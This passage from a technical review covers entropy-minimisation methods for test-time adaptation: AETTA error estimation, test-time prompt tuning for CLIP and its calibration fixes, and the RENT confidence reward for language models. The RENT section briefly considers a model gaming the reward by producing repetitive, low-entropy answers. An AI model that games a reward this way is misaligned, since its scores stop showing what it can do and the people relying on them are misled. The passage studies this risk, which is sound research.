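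Collapse produces the same failure on a larger scale. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate a model's error rate from how often its predictions differ from those of copies with dropout. They prove that the two rates match on average if the share of copies predicting a class equals the probability that the class is right. This condition failed when they ran Tent on CIFAR-100-C without resets. Accuracy fell, confidence rose and the predictions became concentrated in a few classes, so the copies agreed far more often than their accuracy justified.

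AETTA corrects for this by multiplying the disagreement by (E_avg / E_max)⁻³, where E_avg is the entropy of the batch's average prediction and E_max is the largest possible entropy. Suppose a model with 100 classes spreads its average prediction evenly over only ten of them. The ratio is log 10 / log 100, or one half, so AETTA multiplies the disagreement by eight, and a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 40%. If the model's predictions never disagree, the estimated error stays at zero despite the correction. The correction also inflates the estimate when the stream really does contain few classes, because a batch of 64 dog images gives an average prediction as lopsided as a collapsed model's.

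When the model was reset before each corruption, AETTA's estimates on ImageNet-C were off by 9.6 points on average over six adaptation methods, compared with 21.7 points for an estimate from the softmax confidence. The correction doesn't work equally well for every method and dataset. The error on ImageNet-C was about 6 points for Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA but 17.4 for SoTTA, and on CIFAR-100-C it was 20.2 points for EATA.

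An accuracy estimate can be imperfect and still good enough to decide when to reset a model. Lee and colleagues restored the source model whenever AETTA's estimated accuracy dropped suddenly or kept falling. This raised accuracy by 11.7 points, 3 points more than the best alternative, which was given the times when the corruption changed. Press and colleagues had found that the size of the weights was not a reliable warning sign, so AETTA's measure, disagreement corrected for skew, may be more useful for deciding when to reset.

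The size of the perturbation also matters. MIRA adds random noise to the last layer's weights, and Kim and colleagues found that very small noise leaves overconfident predictions unchanged, while very large noise changes the predicted classes and makes the confidence estimates unreliable. For each batch, MIRA tries several noise levels and uses the smallest one that produces noticeable disagreement while leaving most top classes the same. It then minimises entropy, giving more weight to confident, stable predictions.

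On foggy images, MIRA narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy for both the overconfident ResNet-34 and the underconfident EfficientNet-B0. But its loss is still lower for more confident predictions, and a wrong prediction that stays stable under noise gets one of the largest weights. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stability doesn't guarantee correctness.

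## Entropy minimisation in vision-language and language models

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adapts vision-language models such as CLIP to one image at a time and discards the change after each one, so errors can't build up from image to image as they do with Tent. The main harm is miscalibration, and like MEMO, which also resets after every image, TPT can make a model badly overconfident.

### Tuning a prompt on one image

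CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors of the same size. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with those of sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". Each class's logit is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and that class's sentence vector, divided by a temperature of 0.01. Similarities of 0.24 for cat, 0.23 for dog and 0.22 for fox become logits of 24, 23 and 22, which give "cat" a confidence of 0.665.

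The words "a photo of a" are the prompt. Inside the text encoder they are lists of numbers, so gradient descent can adjust them. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, do this as follows:

1. They make 63 randomly cropped copies of the test image, which gives 64 views with the original.
2. CLIP classifies all the views, and TPT keeps the 10% with the lowest entropy, about six.
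3. TPT averages the probabilities of these views and computes the entropy of the average.
4. The optimiser takes one step on the prompt to lower this entropy, with both encoders frozen.
5. CLIP classifies the original image with the tuned prompt, and the prompt then returns to its starting value.

The entropy of the views' average prediction equals the average entropy of their individual predictions plus a term for how much they disagree. Minimising this entropy therefore makes the views more consistent, but also makes each one more certain. If all the views already make the same prediction, with a confidence of 0.7 in "cat", the disagreement term is zero and the loss is ordinary prediction entropy.

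TPT uses entropy to choose views of an image, then minimises entropy on the chosen views. It always keeps about six, even if CLIP's predictions have high entropy on all of them, whereas EATA's entropy filter can reject an image altogether.

With a ViT-B/16 image encoder, TPT raised average accuracy on four variants of ImageNet from 57.2% to 60.8%. Averaging the predictions of 80 hand-written prompts, with no tuning, reached 59.4%. TPT's largest gain, from 47.9% to 54.8%, was on ImageNet-A, the set of unusually hard photographs. With a ResNet-50 encoder, choosing confident views accounted for about half of TPT's gain.

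Resetting the prompt after each image doesn't prevent errors on the current image, so skin lesions could almost vanish from TPT's segmentation masks. Classification makes only one prediction per image, whereas segmentation makes one for each pixel.

### Higher confidence in the same answer

*C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2024) reports that TPT, which takes one step on each test image, raised accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0% on eleven datasets, including flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite images, but also raised the ECE from 4.4% to 11.6%. On the ImageNet variants, the ECE rose from 5.0% to 12.0%.

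The earlier scaling argument doesn't apply directly, because CLIP gives every vector a length of one, so the features can't grow. The angles between them can still change. *D-TPT* (Han and Hwang, 2025) describes how TPT turns the predicted class's text vector towards the image vector and the other text vectors away from it. Because the temperature is low, small changes in angle can change the confidence a lot. If the similarities in the example become 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21, the confidence in "cat" rises from 0.665 to 0.867.

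*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* isolates this effect by looking only at images whose predicted class stayed the same after adaptation. Accuracy on these images can't change, so a rise in confidence can't reflect better answers. The paper calls this rise prediction-preserving sharpening. The table gives results on ImageNet-A for TPT and three other methods. TPS shifts the vectors that represent classes, TDA stores features of test images classified with high confidence for use on later ones, and DPE updates both text and image representations of each class as images arrive.

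| Method | Images with the same answer | Change in confidence (points) | Change in entropy | Change in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9% | +12.9 | −0.50 | +10.5 |
| TPS | 65.9% | +29.7 | −1.28 | +20.3 |
| TDA | 89.9% | +8.8 | −0.35 | +8.6 |
| DPE | 61.2% | +29.5 | −1.21 | +19.2 |

ECE rose less than confidence did. If CLIP had been overconfident in every bin before adaptation, the two increases would have been equal, so part of the added confidence probably corrected underconfidence. This is plausible because answers that adaptation leaves unchanged are more likely to be right.

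Across datasets and methods, larger drops in entropy went with larger increases in ECE. Among the ImageNet-A images whose entropy fell, larger drops also went with a wider gap between the gain in confidence and the gain in accuracy. Images whose entropy didn't fall showed no consistent pattern.

The most extreme case was TPS on the satellite images in EuroSAT, with an accuracy of 44.6% and an ECE of 49.0%. As with MEMO, the ECE is higher than the accuracy, so it must come at least partly from overconfidence. If TPS was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94%.

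### Restoring the original entropy

The same paper proposes a correction, ZAEC, that does not change the adaptation itself. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of a prediction, ZAEC divides the adapted logits by the smallest temperature that brings the entropy back to that of unadapted CLIP. It leaves all other predictions unchanged. In the cat example, the temperature is 2 and the confidence returns to 0.665. If adaptation had changed the answer to "dog" with a confidence of 0.867 and the probabilities were otherwise the same, ZAEC would keep "dog" but lower the confidence to 0.665.

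On eleven datasets of the same kind, ZAEC cut TPT's average ECE from 9.3% to 4.7% and DPE's from 17.2% to 4.5%, while unadapted CLIP had 4.3%. With a single temperature fitted in advance, TPT and DPE had ECEs of 6.3% and 7.2%, respectively. With SaLS, an earlier method that rescales each image's logits to their original range, they had 7.6% and 11.6%. SaLS matched the range almost exactly but still did worse, because the range depends only on the largest and smallest logits and not on how the probability is spread over the other classes.

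A further experiment gives better evidence than the correlations do that lost entropy causes the miscalibration. It restored none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the lost entropy without changing any answer. On both datasets tested, every method's ECE fell with each increase in restored entropy.

ZAEC relies on unadapted CLIP's uncertainty being about right, but CLIP was underconfident on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. DPE's sharpening improved the ECE there from 5.1% to 1.7%, and ZAEC raised it again to 5.4%.

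### Spreading out the class descriptions

Other remedies add a term to TPT's loss during tuning. Yoon and colleagues compared 80 hand-written prompts and found that some had similar accuracy but very different calibration. Among prompts with similar accuracy, the better-calibrated ones gave more widely spread text vectors, and the correlation between this spread and the ECE was −0.76 for ViT-B/16.

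Their method, C-TPT, measures the spread as the average distance of the text vectors from their centre and rewards a larger value:

loss = entropy of the averaged views − λ · (1/C) Σᵢ ‖tᵢ − t̄‖

Here tᵢ is the text vector of class i and t̄ is the mean of all C vectors. C-TPT cut the average ECE on the eleven datasets from 11.6% to 5.1%, and accuracy fell only from 65.0% to 64.8%.

A wide spread around the centre doesn't guarantee that the classes are far apart. If two of four unit-length text vectors point north and the other two point south, their centre is at zero and their average distance from it is 1, the highest possible value, but each class has the same vector as another. Four vectors at right angles to one another would separate all the classes, but their average distance from the centre would be only 0.87.

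*O-TPT* (Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises the cosine similarity between each pair of text vectors. The penalty is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to one another, and 12 for the north–south arrangement. O-TPT's average ECE was 4.2% on the eleven datasets and 4.9% on the ImageNet variants.

Han and Hwang found that a single dimension dominates CLIP's text vectors for every class. A different dimension dominates the image vectors. Their method, D-TPT, applies softmax to the entries of each text vector and penalises departures from an even spread, which reduces the influence of the dominant dimension. They also reran all the methods with the ViT-B/16 model:

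| Method | Eleven datasets: accuracy | ECE | ImageNet variants: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 63.84% | 4.25% | 57.19% | 4.93% |
| TPT | 65.09% | 11.42% | 60.24% | 11.77% |
| C-TPT | 64.46% | 4.97% | 58.33% | 5.42% |
| O-TPT | 63.98% | 4.78% | 58.48% | 5.14% |
| D-TPT | 64.72% | 4.18% | 57.87% | 3.83% |

Better calibration came with lower accuracy. On the ImageNet variants, TPT improved accuracy over unadapted CLIP by 3 points, C-TPT by 1.1 and D-TPT by only 0.7. Yoon and colleagues reported a much smaller gap between C-TPT and TPT (59.6% against 59.9%), possibly because they reduced λ from 50 to 20 for these datasets. With a ResNet-50 encoder, no method was better calibrated on average than unadapted CLIP.

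Han and Hwang also measured how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, with the same kind of averaged error rate that Lee and colleagues used on Waterbirds. On the eleven datasets, this rate was 18.4% for unadapted CLIP, 18.6% for TPT and between 18.2% and 18.8% for the three remedies. So TPT hardly changed the ranking and mainly damaged the level of confidence. This may explain why correcting confidence after adaptation, as ZAEC does, works so well.

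It is still unclear why these penalties help, and Han and Hwang say that a complete theory is missing. D-TPT improved calibration although its text vectors were about as closely bunched as TPT's, so the vectors don't need to be widely spread. Han and Hwang observed that D-TPT keeps the distribution of confidence closer to that of unadapted CLIP, which helps where TPT adds a lot of overconfidence. They present D-TPT as a failure case on Stanford Cars, where Yoon and colleagues had found that TPT reduced a ResNet-50's calibration error from 4.7% to 3.8%.

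*Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead pretrains the prompt, without using any data, so that tuning starts in a flatter region of the loss. It still minimises entropy afterwards, as the three penalty methods do.

### Tuning on some views and answering from another

TPT minimises the entropy of the prediction averaged over several views of an image, but takes its answer and confidence from the original image alone. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* that, after adaptation, the averaged prediction and the original image gave different classes for 20.9% of images. For those images, tuning had raised the model's confidence in a class other than its final answer. Tuning also lowered the entropy of wrong predictions almost as much as that of right ones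 (by 0.44 and 0.50). On a dataset of textures, wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.61.

Their method replaces the entropy loss. It softens or sharpens each view's prediction, averages the results into a target p_aug, and trains the original image's prediction p to match it:

loss = Σₖ p_aug,ₖ log(p_aug,ₖ / pₖ)

The loss is zero whenever the two predictions match, at any level of confidence. Gradient descent moves the original image's logit for class k in proportion to p_aug,ₖ − pₖ. If the target gives "cat" 0.5 and the original image gives it 0.8, the cat logit goes down, whereas an entropy loss never lowers the leading class's logit.

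The temperature for each view is 10 − 9.9α, where α is the view's confidence, so only views with a confidence above about 0.91 get sharper. A view with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gets a temperature of 3.4, which lowers its confidence to 0.43. The method therefore gives low-confidence predictions unless most views are nearly certain, and a view that is certain but wrong adds at most 1/N to the average over N views.

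On ten datasets, this method had an ECE of 3.7%, compared with 4.5% for O-TPT and 11.7% for TPT. Its accuracy was 65.7%, about one percentage point higher than TPT's. With the new loss alone, the ECE was 6.2%, and with the temperatures and the old loss, it was 8.7%. After tuning, the prediction from the averaged views differed from the prediction for the original image on only 4.2% of images. Entropy fell by about 0.25 for correct predictions and rose by about 0.14 for wrong ones, although the method used no labels.

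The advantage was larger when tuning started from a prompt already trained on labelled examples. TPT's ECE was then 18.4%, O-TPT's 7.9% and the new method's 4.6%. On the original ImageNet images, however, the new method's ECE was 3.4%, higher than O-TPT's 2.0% and unadapted CLIP's 2.1%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how sensitive the method is to its two temperature limits. They also let the target change during the update and leave comparison with a fixed target to future work.

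### Low entropy as a reward for language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token comes from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use the entropy of these distributions to train the model without correct answers. Their method, RENT, uses reinforcement learning, which makes responses with a high reward more likely:

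1. The model writes five responses to a question.
2. RENT computes the entropy at every token and averages it over the response. The reward is minus this average.
3. A learning algorithm called GRPO compares the rewards within a group and makes the better responses more likely.

Tent sharpens a prediction directly, whereas RENT favours whole lines of reasoning that end up more certain, which may lead to a different answer. Like Tent, though, RENT has no labels, so it can also reinforce a wrong answer. If the most certain of five responses is wrong, it gets the largest reward.

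Prabhudesai and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500, AMC and AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Two rewards were controls, one given at random and one given for putting the answer in the required format. TTRL, another method without labels, rewards the answer the model gives most often.

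| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Correct format | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Most frequent answer (TTRL) | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

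RENT gained 7.5 points on average, but a random reward gained 2.6, so about a third of the improvement doesn't depend on entropy. RENT's lead over TTRL comes entirely from AIME, where it answered about three more of the 30 problems correctly.

On every benchmark except GSM8K, the model trained on the questions it was tested on. This is legitimate for adaptation without labels, but it doesn't show whether the model reasons better on new questions. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, RENT clearly beat the format reward on only one of the six models, Mistral-7B (49.2% against 39.3%), and was slightly behind on three. Some of these models already scored about 90%, which left little room for improvement.

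### Calibration and degenerate answers

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence rose together during two training runs. They conclude that the model is well calibrated overall, but a correlation doesn't establish that. On AMC, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 42% to 52%. If its average confidence had risen from 60% to 95%, the correlation would still be strong, but the gap between confidence and accuracy would have grown from 18 points to 43. They don't report an ECE for these runs.

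Prabhudesai and colleagues' analysis of which tokens matter also gives reason for caution. Before training, low entropy in the last part of a response was the best sign of a correct answer, and low entropy in the first part was a much weaker one. Entropy on the final answer's tokens was also a poor guide. They infer that confidence in those tokens is not well calibrated, although a user would probably look there first.

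The reward doesn't rule out degenerate answers. A response that repeats one phrase has almost no entropy, because each token is easy to predict from the ones before it, so it would get close to the highest possible reward. Three features of the training make this less likely:

- RENT can only reinforce responses that the model actually produces, and a capable model rarely produces such repetition at the start.
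- The learning rate is very low, and the training limits the size of each update.
- A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting version, although its weight is only 0.001.

Prabhudesai and colleagues show two sensible solutions, one to a school problem and one to an AIME problem, as evidence that the model hadn't learned to exploit the reward. The model's higher scores are better evidence, since a model that had collapsed into repetition would have scored close to zero. The researchers still warn that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically" and that using it without safeguards could be dangerous.

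Unlike TPT, RENT doesn't reset between questions, so a harmful update affects later responses and errors can accumulate. The 2026 version of *ZeroSiam* applies its safeguard against collapse to language-model reasoning as well as image classification, and reports more stable results than earlier methods.
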